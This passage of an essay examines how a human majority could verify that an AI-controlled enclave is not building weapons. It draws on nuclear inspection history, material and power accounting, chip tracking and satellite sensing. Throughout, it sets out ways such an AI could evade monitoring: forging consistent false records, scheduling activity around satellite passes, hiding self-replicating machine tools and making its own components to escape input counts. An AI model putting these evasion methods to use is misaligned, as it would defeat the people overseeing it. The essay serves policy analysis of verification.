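War can also start when the two sides agree about their odds of winning but can't trust each other to keep a bargain. If the AI will be far stronger in ten years, it may demand better terms then, so the majority has a motive to attack while it can still win. Monitoring helps if the extra strength would come from a secret weapons programme, but not if the enclave is growing within the rules. In that case, an accurate report of rapid growth could even prompt an earlier attack. Goldstein recommends limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow, which would at least give inspectors something to check. Negotiations would be difficult, because any agreement about how far an AI may improve itself, or about admitting inspectors, also changes the balance of power.

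Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs would lack *focal points*, conspicuous limits such as a coastline or the taboo on nuclear weapons that help enemies keep a war small. An enclave's border is one such limit, which is why Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Monitors could report border crossings, but they could not help the two sides agree to spare each other's civilians or cities, because the AI would have none.

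The argument assumes AIs of roughly human-level power. Goldstein doesn't think the model applies when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, because that side would lose very little by going to war. An unarmed enclave might face an opponent with nearly that much advantage. If d were small, there would be few peaceful bargains to choose from, and the enclave would have a strong reason to want a weapon.

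### Managed access

Under *managed access*, inspectors enter a site but the host may limit what they see, for instance by covering equipment, as long as it finds another way to answer their questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention and some IAEA agreements allow this. During negotiations on the convention in 1984, the office of the American defence secretary wanted unimpeded access to every military or government-owned facility. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that any country could then get into a secret American site by lodging a complaint.

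The INF Treaty also restricted access. It let the Americans continuously monitor the gate of one Soviet missile factory. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but Nitze's standard allowed for that.

Managed access needs no new technology, and in an enclave it could work for detecting large objects that have to leave a factory by the gate. It is much less useful for detecting work on a pathogen, because the whole programme could fit in one covered cabinet.

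### Sensors that report only a verdict

The factory where the Americans were stationed made two missiles with identical first stages, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. American engineers built an X-ray scanner that could tell them apart by measuring the second stage through the closed canister. Opening every canister would have revealed the design of the SS-25. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than agreed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the treaty as an example of inventive verification and argues that no comparable method can yet detect harmful outcomes from AI systems in advance.

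A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further by convincing somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a physical version for nuclear warheads, developed at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The host wants to prove that two objects are identical. It prepares two films that already carry the negative of the object's X-ray image and seals them in boxes. The inspectors put one box behind each object and switch on the radiation. If the objects match the negatives, both films turn a uniform grey and reveal nothing about the design. A host with one fake could prepare a film to match it, but if the inspectors decide at random which film goes behind which object, the host has only a 50% chance of going undetected. After ten rounds, that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

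*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes such a system. But the method needs a genuine warhead for comparison, and it can test only what the host brings out. An enclave that is allowed no warheads would have nothing to present. The method might still help confirm that a sealed machine matches an approved, harmless design.

Zero-knowledge methods can also protect records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a scheme in which a state makes *cryptographic commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes whose contents it can't change later. The state then proves that the contents obey the treaty without opening the envelopes. The developers have completed a prototype but have run it only in simulation. An enclave could use a similar scheme to prove that the uranium listed in its secret ledger totals less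 than a limit, but not that the ledger lists all its uranium.

### An AI inspector that answers yes or no

A neutral inspectorate could see everything and report only violations. Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to trust it, and that American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq. The enclave would have even more trouble finding a neutral party, because nearly everyone else belongs to the majority.

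Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using an AI model as an intermediary between the two sides. Both sides agree on the model, the question it will answer, the data it may read and the answers it may give. The model reads both sides' secrets, gives one of the permitted answers and keeps no memory of the session. In an idealised version, engineers would X-ray the hardware to check it against its blueprints and seal it in a cage that blocks radio signals.

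In early 2025 Shumailov and colleagues judged that existing technology could only partly provide the properties this approach needs. They also acknowledged that its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proofs. But a model can answer questions too vague for cryptography. A cryptographic protocol can compare two numbers, but it can't easily decide whether laboratory notes describe a vaccine or a weapon.

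*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype that runs a language model inside a secure part of a chip that other software can't read. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it, along with a fresh random number, using a secret key, so each party can confirm that the agreed program is running now. A separate module checks the answers and rewrites any that give away protected information. In tests, the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. Running such a model with purely cryptographic methods can take hundreds of seconds for each word or part of a word.

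The tests involved answering questions about private documents, finding what private lists had in common and searching a private database. None concerned weapons. Duddu and He also assume that everybody trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they exclude attacks that infer secrets from indirect clues such as timing. Both assumptions would be a problem in an enclave. Neither the AI nor the majority would be likely to trust a chip made by the other.

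*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rated AI-run review of secret data as moderately feasible within one to four years, provided that the reviewing model was competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate. Whether the model could resist deception by a smarter AI is a separate problem.

Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if the majority can choose the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one location among a million. But with fixed questions, an AI inspector could cover more kinds of weapons work than any other method here, because it could read purchase records, software and experimental results as well as examine computing. It would still see only what the enclave let it see.

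### A data centre both sides trust

Scher and Thiergart also describe a *mutually trusted data centre*, one that both sides believe is secure enough not to leak secrets. The monitored party declares what it has used its chips for. A verifier picks some of the declared jobs, reruns them in the trusted data centre and compares the results. If the remaining unchecked chip time is too short for a forbidden training run, the party has shown that it did not carry one out.

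They say this kind of shared infrastructure would be hard to build, and that most of the methods they review need years of research first. Physical access could often substitute for these methods, but it would bring back the danger they were meant to avoid. Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), concluding that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to levels that nuclear arms control had handled. That preparation included developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets.

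*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests two simpler measures for declared data centres. Cameras could show whether anybody had moved or tampered with the chips, and checks on the building's design could rule out hidden rooms. Undeclared data centres, such as those under water, would be much harder to find.

Re-running declared jobs is better for detecting large training runs than weapons design. The IAEA's sampling formula shows roughly how much better. Suppose an enclave declares 1,000 equal jobs. If a forbidden training run takes up 100 of them, a verifier has a 90% chance of catching it by re-running 23. If a weapon design takes up only one, the verifier has to re-run 900 for the same chance. Re-running jobs also wouldn't reveal a workshop that used no declared computers.

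To verify that nobody was using an AI model to make weapons, inspectors would have to know about every running copy and supervise each one. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the model in a few closely guarded places. A company might accept this for a product it sells, but a model that rules an enclave would have to let the majority watch every place where it could be switched off.

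### Choosing limits that need less access

The two sides could also change what they forbid. SALT I, for example, limited silos because satellites could see them. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that inspectors would not have had to tell a lorry from an army transport, but no government would have accepted such a ban.

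An enclave might agree to give up some technologies entirely. If no humans live there, it has little use for medical laboratories and could give up work on pathogens. Any pathogen laboratory would then be a violation, and inspectors would not have to study the experiments inside. The enclave could also give up uranium enrichment if it had other sources of power. These bans would remove the innocent explanations for the most dangerous equipment, although inspectors would still have to find it.

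The enclave could also admit inspectors in stages. In 1959 the Soviet Union proposed widening inspections as both sides disarmed, so that neither could use what it learned to attack the other. This would reassure the enclave only if the majority also disarmed, which it might refuse to do while it faced other dangers. And the enclave could not give up its computers at any stage, because the AI runs on them.

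## Declarations and accounting for materials, power and chips

Inspectors can't judge what they find in an enclave until they know what is supposed to be there. The first step is therefore a declaration, in which the enclave lists its nuclear material, power stations, chips and factories. The list is *correct* if everything on it exists in the stated place and quantity, and *complete* if the enclave has left nothing out.

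Inspectors can test a declaration's correctness by visiting the places it lists and measuring a sample of what they find. Suppose an enclave declares 300 containers of uranium in two stores, and inspectors find all 300. They have confirmed the list, but they would have got the same result if the enclave had a third store. To check completeness, they would have to rule out a third store anywhere in the territory, and the list doesn't show where one might be.

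Before 1991, IAEA nuclear inspectors mostly didn't check whether a country's first declaration was complete. They tacitly assumed it was. The agency has checked routinely since then, a change prompted by South Africa, but it believes it can't do so effectively unless the state cooperates closely. PNNL, an American government laboratory, has collected the recollections of agency officials from this period, covering South Africa, Iraq and North Korea.

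### South Africa's unmentioned bombs

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement that September. Four days later the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's list of nuclear material was complete. The first inspectors arrived in November. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how the inspectors spent months comparing the plants' operating records with the accounts and analysing the material. They needed a lot of help from South African officials to get into closed plants and find old records.

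In March 1993, sixteen months after the inspections began, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. According to South African History Online, the government had secretly taken apart six finished bombs and a seventh partly built one in 1990 and 1991. The agreement required South Africa to list its nuclear material but not to explain its past use, so the government could declare the uranium from its bombs without mentioning the bombs.

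The agency added weapons experts to its team and began investigating the programme's history. This was difficult because the government had destroyed about 12,000 documents. But the government also invited the agency to every site the programme had used, as *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) recounts. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the agency eventually concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

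South Africa was close to the best case for an inspector. The programme was small, and the government had already given it up and wanted other countries to believe that it had. An enclave hiding a weapons programme would help inspectors much less, and it might also be better at forging records. Inspectors in South Africa could compare several sets of records made by different people over many years. A human forger would struggle to keep thousands of pages consistent, but a capable AI could probably write a consistent false history of a factory within a few hours.

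The majority could make this harder by requiring the enclave to hand over records as it creates them, or to seal them with cryptographic commitments, as some researchers have proposed for warhead inventories. The AI could still lie from the first day, but it would have to do so before knowing what other evidence the inspectors would find.

The first declaration is the hardest to check because there is no earlier one to compare it with. If the majority hands over a territory under a bargain, it can count the machines and material there beforehand. But if an AI takes over an existing state, it inherits everything the state had, including anything its government kept secret, and the monitor would have to reconstruct the history of those holdings, as inspectors did in South Africa.

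### The material balance

Once inspectors have a trusted starting figure, they can use *material accountancy* to check whether any material has gone missing. They compare what should be in a plant with what they measure there:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, ships out 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. It should have 600 kg left, so 40 kg is unaccounted for. That is five significant quantities of 8 kg each, or enough for about five weapons.

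The gap may also be only measurement error. If the measurement of the plutonium passing through the plant has a standard error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An honest operator would often find a gap of 40 kg, which would sometimes be a surplus.

If inspectors raised the alarm whenever the gap exceeded 8 kg, they would accuse honest plants nearly half the time. To keep false alarms to 1%, they would have to ignore any gap below about 186 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then have a 1.3% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 1% if nothing had been taken. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 289 kg, enough for 36 weapons.

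More measurements help only if their errors are independent. Suppose the plutonium passes through in 1,000 batches of 8 kg, each measured to within 1%. If the errors are random, they largely cancel out and leave an uncertainty of only 2.5 kg over the year. But if the scale always reads 1% too high, the errors add up to 80 kg. Inspectors therefore need to check that the instruments are calibrated, or bring their own.

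They can also close the accounts more often. A month's plutonium is 667 kg, so a 1% error is about 6.7 kg, and the chance of catching somebody who takes 8 kg in one month rises to 13%. But a thief who took 0.67 kg a month would still have enough for a weapon after a year, and the chance of an alarm in any given month would fall back to 1.3%.

Because accounting is this imprecise at a large plant, inspectors also put seals on containers and cameras over the doors to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where the material is and what has happened to it. They don't need to weigh a container again if an intact seal shows nobody has opened it. If the record breaks, they have to find and measure everything again.

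### Balancing the enclave's power

A monitor could account for electricity in the same way, because the power an enclave generates must equal the power it uses, loses and stores. Power is an appealing measure because computers, factories and laboratories all need it.

If the enclave generates 10 GW and the meters are accurate to 0.5%, the uncertainty is 50 MW. That could run roughly 36,000 AI chips at about 1.4 kW each, including each chip's share of the server and cooling. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year needs well under 1 MW, and a small biological laboratory needs even less, so the metering error could hide either one.

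The balance would still reveal large projects. If the enclave secretly ran a 1 GW data centre from its declared power stations, the gap would be 20 times the uncertainty. Power accounts can therefore put an upper limit on hidden industry, but that limit is far too high to rule out most of the weapons that a majority would worry about.

The monitor could lower the ceiling by metering each large user separately. With 100 users of 100 MW each, the uncertainty for each would be 0.5 MW, and the total uncertainty would fall to 5 MW if the errors were independent. If all the meters had the same fault, perhaps because the enclave had built them, the total would still be 50 MW. Power lines also lose a few per cent of what they carry as heat, and the monitor would have to estimate this loss. The enclave could try to hide 50 MW by claiming that its cables lost slightly more power than they did.

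Two kinds of cheating don't appear in the balance. A hidden generator can power a hidden factory without either being connected to the metered grid. The enclave can also misuse declared power, and the meter readings will still be correct if it designs a weapon on computers that are supposed to be forecasting the weather.

### Chips and other things that can be counted

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for tracking them. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, and it sets out a draft treaty to enforce such a halt. The treaty doesn't deal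 with weapons programmes, but a monitor could use the same methods to limit an enclave's hidden computing.

Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would first find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power use, short-notice inspections and tips from insiders. New chips would be easier to track, because only a few companies make them and inspectors could follow each one from the factory. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

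The draft sets a low limit because a small cluster is slow. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach that total, whereas the 36,000 that could be hidden in the 50 MW gap would take less than a day. But 16 chips use only about 22 kW, so enforcing the limit depends on counting the chips. A monitor relying on power meters alone would have to measure the enclave's 10 GW to within about 0.0002%.

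With an enclave, the majority would have an important advantage because it makes the chips. It could count chip exports at its own factories and ports and compare the total with the enclave's declaration. The enclave couldn't alter these export records, although they would miss smuggled chips.

Even so, the records could be wrong about which chips had failed. Chips wear out, and an enclave with a million of them might report 30,000 failures in a year. If a third of those chips still worked, the enclave would have 10,000 working chips that were no longer on record. The majority could close this gap by replacing a chip only after receiving the failed one.

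The majority can also count imported machine tools, the computer-controlled mills and lathes that cut metal parts, because they are bulky and have serial numbers. But the same tool can make parts for tractors or missiles, so a missing tool is weaker evidence of weapons development than missing plutonium, which has few innocent uses. It would also be hard to say how many missing tools are too many, as there is no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

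Fissile material is the best of these inputs to count, but counting it does not help the monitor detect work on pathogens, drones or software. Chips are relevant to more kinds of weapon, but an AI might need only a small share of its declared chips to design a weapon.

### When the enclave makes its own

All these accounts depend on knowing what enters the enclave. Once the enclave can make an item itself, the monitor has to measure production as well as imports, and an undeclared factory adds stock that doesn't appear in the accounts.

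In February 2021 the IAEA lost access to the workshops where Iran makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and assembles and tests them. Since then the agency has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has, even though until June 2025 it could still visit the declared plants where many of them were running.

Hidden machine tools would be a worse problem, because they can help make more machine tools. If an enclave hid ten tools and everything else needed to copy them, and could double their number every year, it would have 320 after five years and more than 10,000 after ten. Omitting ten tools from the first declaration would hardly matter if their number stayed fixed, but they could grow into a hidden industry.

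If the enclave can make its own chips, the monitor can instead count the lithography machines that print them. If the enclave learns to make those too, the monitor can count the lenses and lasers inside them. Counting inputs this way works as long as the enclave has to import some essential part. An AI that expected to be monitored would have a good reason to learn to make that part, and could do much of the research without importing anything.

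Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they share the worry that verification will get harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. Their draft would therefore control exports of chip-making equipment and ban research that would make verification harder.

An agreement with an enclave could go further and ban it from making chips, in exchange for a guaranteed supply. Any chip factory would then be a violation, so the monitor would not have to count its output. The AI might refuse to depend on a rival for the hardware it runs on. The majority would have the best chance of getting this ban early, while the enclave still needed imports, because the majority would have little to offer once the enclave was self-sufficient.

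### Iran after June 2025

In early June 2025 the IAEA had detailed accounts of Iran's declared uranium. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%, and reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to get there. No other country that has pledged under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons has built up such a stock.

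The accounting was a very good check on the declared stock. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg and estimated the remaining 8 kg from the plants' past operating records. Those 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifth of a significant quantity. The whole stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure.

The agency was less sure that Iran's list was complete. In 2021 Iran stopped applying an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access, and it also stopped telling the agency about new plants at the planning stage. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency asked to see it immediately, and Iran agreed. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that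 inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. They have never visited the plant, and they still don't know exactly where it is.

The Israeli strikes lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By the end of July the agency was telling Iran that the monthly check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

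Some inspections did resume. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for returning to all the sites, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution demanding information. By late February 2026, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), inspectors had visited nearly all the declared facilities that the attacks had missed. They had not visited any that were hit, including those where Iran had enriched and stored the uranium that worried them most.

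The agency instead bought commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images also showed activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not confirm its nature or purpose without going there. A lorry outside a tunnel could be taking uranium away, clearing rubble or delivering concrete. One lorry could carry the whole 60% stock, which would weigh about 650 kg in the chemical form Iran kept it in, not counting the containers.

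On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a new war, and the agency stopped its inspections for a second time. It has since returned only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian version of the agency's November report, describes a memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. If a final agreement had followed, Iran's enriched uranium could have been diluted inside the country while the agency watched. President Trump declared the memorandum dead three weeks later, and in September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

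The IAEA's latest report is dated 13 November 2026. The National quotes the agency as "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Tabnak points out that this is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything. The agency can't say how much enriched uranium Iran now has, or where it is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

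Many officials nevertheless think they know where the uranium is. In February the agency and Western governments believed that most of the 60% stock was intact, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), and in June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described a "widespread impression" that it had not moved. He has also seen no sign that Iran has tried to repair its bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). These officials may well be right, but before the strikes the agency could account for nearly every kilogram. Now, even if most of the stock is still there, enough for one or two weapons could be missing.

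Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because the American president keeps threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes a letter that gives this reason. Iran may have other reasons, but this one isn't absurd, since a report on where the uranium is would also help anyone planning an attack. An enclave could give the same reason after any strike or threat, and the majority could not easily tell whether it was sincere.

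If inspectors get back in, they may not be able to establish what happened while they were away. Suppose they find 400 kg of the 60% uranium. The missing 41 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Iran could say that the bombing had buried or scattered it, and this might be true. The strikes have added an unmeasured loss to the material balance. Even finding all 441 kg would not show whether Iran had enriched other uranium in the meantime at a plant the inspectors had never seen.

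A break in monitoring would do more damage in an enclave than in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors can weigh the uranium again. Inspectors could recount the enclave's chips, but they would not learn from the count what the chips had computed during the break or how many copies of the results the AI had made. The majority could ask for sealed recorders with their own power supply that kept working through a dispute, but it would still need the enclave's permission to collect them.

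## What can be seen from outside the territory

If the enclave keeps inspectors out, the majority can still watch it from orbit, from across the border and from ships offshore. It needs no permission, since governments accept that satellites may pass over their territory, although aircraft need consent to enter it. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) think remote monitoring could complement inspections and make verification less intrusive, which would suit an enclave worried about inspectors mapping its weak points. But outside sensors detect roofs, heat, gases and vibrations, and the monitor has to infer from these whether there is a weapons programme.

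### Cameras, heat sensors and radar

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. The smallest detail they can make out is roughly 1.22λh/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light, h is the satellite's height and D is the width of its mirror. A satellite 617 km up with a 1.1-metre mirror can separate objects about 38 cm apart. The sharpest images on general sale have pixels about 30 cm wide, which is enough for an analyst to tell a lorry from a car. To separate objects 10 cm apart from 500 km up, a satellite would need a 3.4-metre mirror, wider than the Hubble telescope's. A larger mirror doesn't help a satellite see through roofs or clouds, or in darkness. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any moment.

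Thermal satellites measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they also work at night. Their images are coarser than visible-light images because the wavelength is nearly twenty times longer. Thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of 100 m, and in 2023 the British company SatVu reached about 3.5 m with a satellite that failed within months. Zhang and von Hippel (2000) showed that commercial satellites could detect the warm roofs of large gaseous-diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by an older method that uses a lot of electricity. Clouds block thermal sensors too, and a roof's temperature also depends on sun, wind and roofing material. At Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, thermal images have sometimes matched known periods of operation and at other times shown almost nothing.

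Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. The best commercial ones show details of 25 cm or less. Analysts can also compare two passes to measure how far the ground has moved. With a wavelength of 3 cm, a shift of 1.5 cm towards or away from the satellite changes the returning wave by a full cycle, so radar can reveal ground sinking by a few millimetres over a new tunnel. But radar shows only the outside of a building, and a deep tunnel in hard rock may not disturb the surface at all.

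### Radio signals

Groups of satellites can locate a radio transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. A timing error of one microsecond corresponds to about 300 m. The method works even when the signal is encrypted, and test flights of missiles or drones often send measurements by radio. However, an AI that runs its factories over buried optical cables would give an interceptor very little, and it would have no employees whose phone calls could be intercepted.

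Machines also emit radio waves by accident. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) models the signal from the electric motors that spin centrifuges. These motors run at around 1,000 cycles a second, which corresponds to a wavelength of 300 km. Within a few tens of kilometres of such a source, the magnetic field falls with roughly the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the signal. The signal soon disappears into background noise from ordinary electrical equipment.

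### Air, water and ground vibrations

Reactors leak small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton, which travel far because they react with almost nothing. Half of the remaining xenon-135 decays every nine hours, so less than a thousandth is left after four days. Krypton-85 lasts for years, but civilian plants have put so much of it into the air that a small new source is hard to detect. An operator can also trap the gases before they escape. Even an underground nuclear explosion may leave nothing to collect if the rock holds the gas in. International monitoring stations found no radioactive trace of North Korea's 2009 test.

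Enrichment plants leave a different trace, a dust called uranyl fluoride. It forms when uranium hexafluoride, the gas inside centrifuges, leaks into moist air, and it comes only from uranium processing. *Uranium Signatures* notes that water and soil can also carry traces of enriched uranium, so the majority could test rivers flowing out of the enclave. These methods work only if material escapes, and a sealed biological laboratory might release nothing unless it had an accident.

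Seismic and infrasound networks are very good at detecting explosions. Seismometers measure vibrations in the ground, and infrasound stations measure pressure waves in the air that are too low in pitch for people to hear. In hard rock, a nuclear explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT has a seismic magnitude of about 4.4, and each tenfold reduction in size lowers the magnitude by about 0.75. In much of the Northern Hemisphere, the international test-ban network can detect events of about magnitude 3.5, which corresponds to an explosion of roughly 50 tonnes in hard rock, about 1/300 the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Soft ground weakens the seismic signal, and the infrasound from a small or buried explosion may be too faint to detect.

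A ring of sensors along the border would detect smaller events, including blasting for tunnels, but the blasts alone wouldn't show whether the tunnels were for a mine or a weapons factory. None of these instruments would detect an untested bomb or a weapon that doesn't explode.

### How often satellites pass

If an event lasts d hours and a satellite passes every T hours, the chance that a pass falls during the event is d/T, up to 100%. One pass a day catches a two-hour event 2/24 of the time, or about 8%. Passes every two hours would be just enough to catch every such event. With a pass every 48 minutes, or 30 a day, satellites would catch each event two or three times if nothing blocked the view.

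The extra passes help when there are clouds. If each pass had an independent 50% chance of being blocked, the 48-minute schedule would still catch about 81% of two-hour events. But clouds often last for hours. If they blocked either every pass during an event or none, the schedule would catch only 50% of events, and catching a majority would require radar. Spacing the passes evenly also helps, because 30 passes a day at random times would miss about 7% of events even under a clear sky.

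These figures assume that the timing of the event is unrelated to when satellites pass overhead. Anyone can calculate an orbit, so an AI could schedule the event to avoid a single daily pass every time. A satellite that stayed above one spot would remove the gaps, but it would have to orbit at 36,000 km and, by the formula above, would need a 24-metre mirror to separate objects a metre apart. The majority could more easily launch several dozen low-orbit satellites.

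Repeated activity is also easier to detect. Suppose a programme needs 45 deliveries, each visible for two hours at an unplanned time. With one clear satellite pass a day, the chance of photographing at least one delivery is 98%. With only five deliveries, it is 35%. An analyst would still have to recognise that a photographed lorry belonged to a weapons programme.

### Al Kibar, Fordow and Yongbyon

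Syria secretly built a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Satellites could photograph the building, but the builders had added false walls and a false roof to hide its shape. The reactor never started, so it released no heat or radioactive gas. According to the television station 6abc, American intelligence officials said they had known of a joint nuclear project since 2003, but they became certain only in 2007, when they obtained dozens of ground-level photographs. World Nuclear News' *US convinced of Syria's covert activity* adds that their other evidence included visa applications by North Korean nuclear scientists and records of North Korean purchases for Syria.

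Israel bombed Syria's reactor at Deir el-Zour on 6 September 2007, and Syria denied for years that the site had been a reactor. Inspectors got wider access only after the Assad government fell in 2024. In September 2026, the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* reported that the IAEA had also found that Syria failed to declare a fuel factory and a fuel store. Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* recounts that the new government did not tell the agency about one site until July 2026, and that inspectors found 73 tonnes of uranium metal there, 55 of them in fuel rods. Israel had bombed the entrances to that site in late 2024, so it evidently knew the site was important long before inspectors went inside.

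Iran dug its Fordow enrichment plant into a mountain near Qom. The IAEA later found signs of construction in satellite images from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, but images of tunnel entrances didn't show what the tunnels were for. Western governments combined several kinds of intelligence before they were confident of the tunnels' purpose. Iran told the agency about the plant in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France exposed it. No centrifuges were running yet, so the detection counts as a success, although it took years.

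Yongbyon is the most worrying case because analysts were already watching it. In November 2010 North Korean officials invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to see a building there that had been a fuel workshop when he visited in 2008. From an observation deck he saw what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges, far more than he and most other analysts had expected. They told him work had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the inspectors. Satellite images showed the building's new blue roof, about 120 m long, but nobody outside the country had worked out what was under it. Hecker concluded that a similar plant elsewhere would be hard to find.

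Analysts have since become better at recognising North Korean plants. In June 2025 the IAEA said a new building at Yongbyon was similar in dimensions and features to Kangson, an enrichment plant near the capital. In *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, Lewis and Lair identified the likely building, which had a central hall about 95 m long and 24 m wide. Earlier halls at Yongbyon and in Pakistan, which had supplied North Korea with centrifuges, were almost exactly as long. Beyond Parallel, a North Korea research project, says construction began in mid-December 2024, so outsiders had found the building within six months.

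North Korea itself provided the proof in June 2026, when its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un visiting an enrichment plant. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that the IAEA matched the photographs to satellite images taken during construction. The photographs showed centrifuges on two floors, with room for up to 28 groups of linked machines.

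Even experts with the same images can disagree. Researchers publicly identified Kangson as an enrichment plant in 2018. *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* notes that the main hall's roof was free of snow in eight winter images while nearby roofs were covered. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) concluded the opposite. The IAEA now says Kangson does enrich uranium. A newer extension at Yongbyon went up between mid-September and late October 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's Yongbyon expansion raises uranium output concerns* reports an estimate that it could hold enough centrifuges to make 37 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, but the building could also hold offices or storage.

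Weapons plants in an AI-controlled enclave would probably be harder to identify. Analysts recognised the 2025 building because North Korea had kept copying an old layout. An AI could design each plant from scratch, and it would have no reason to publish photographs of a leader's visit.

### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that anyone can reliably find a small centrifuge plant from a distance. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives the physical reasons. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre of floor, similar to an average food-service building, while a gaseous-diffusion plant uses 10,000. The centrifuge plant can also fit in an ordinary industrial building. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks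 out, and outsiders can't detect it from more than a few kilometres away. A monitor would therefore need to know the plant's location already in order to detect it.

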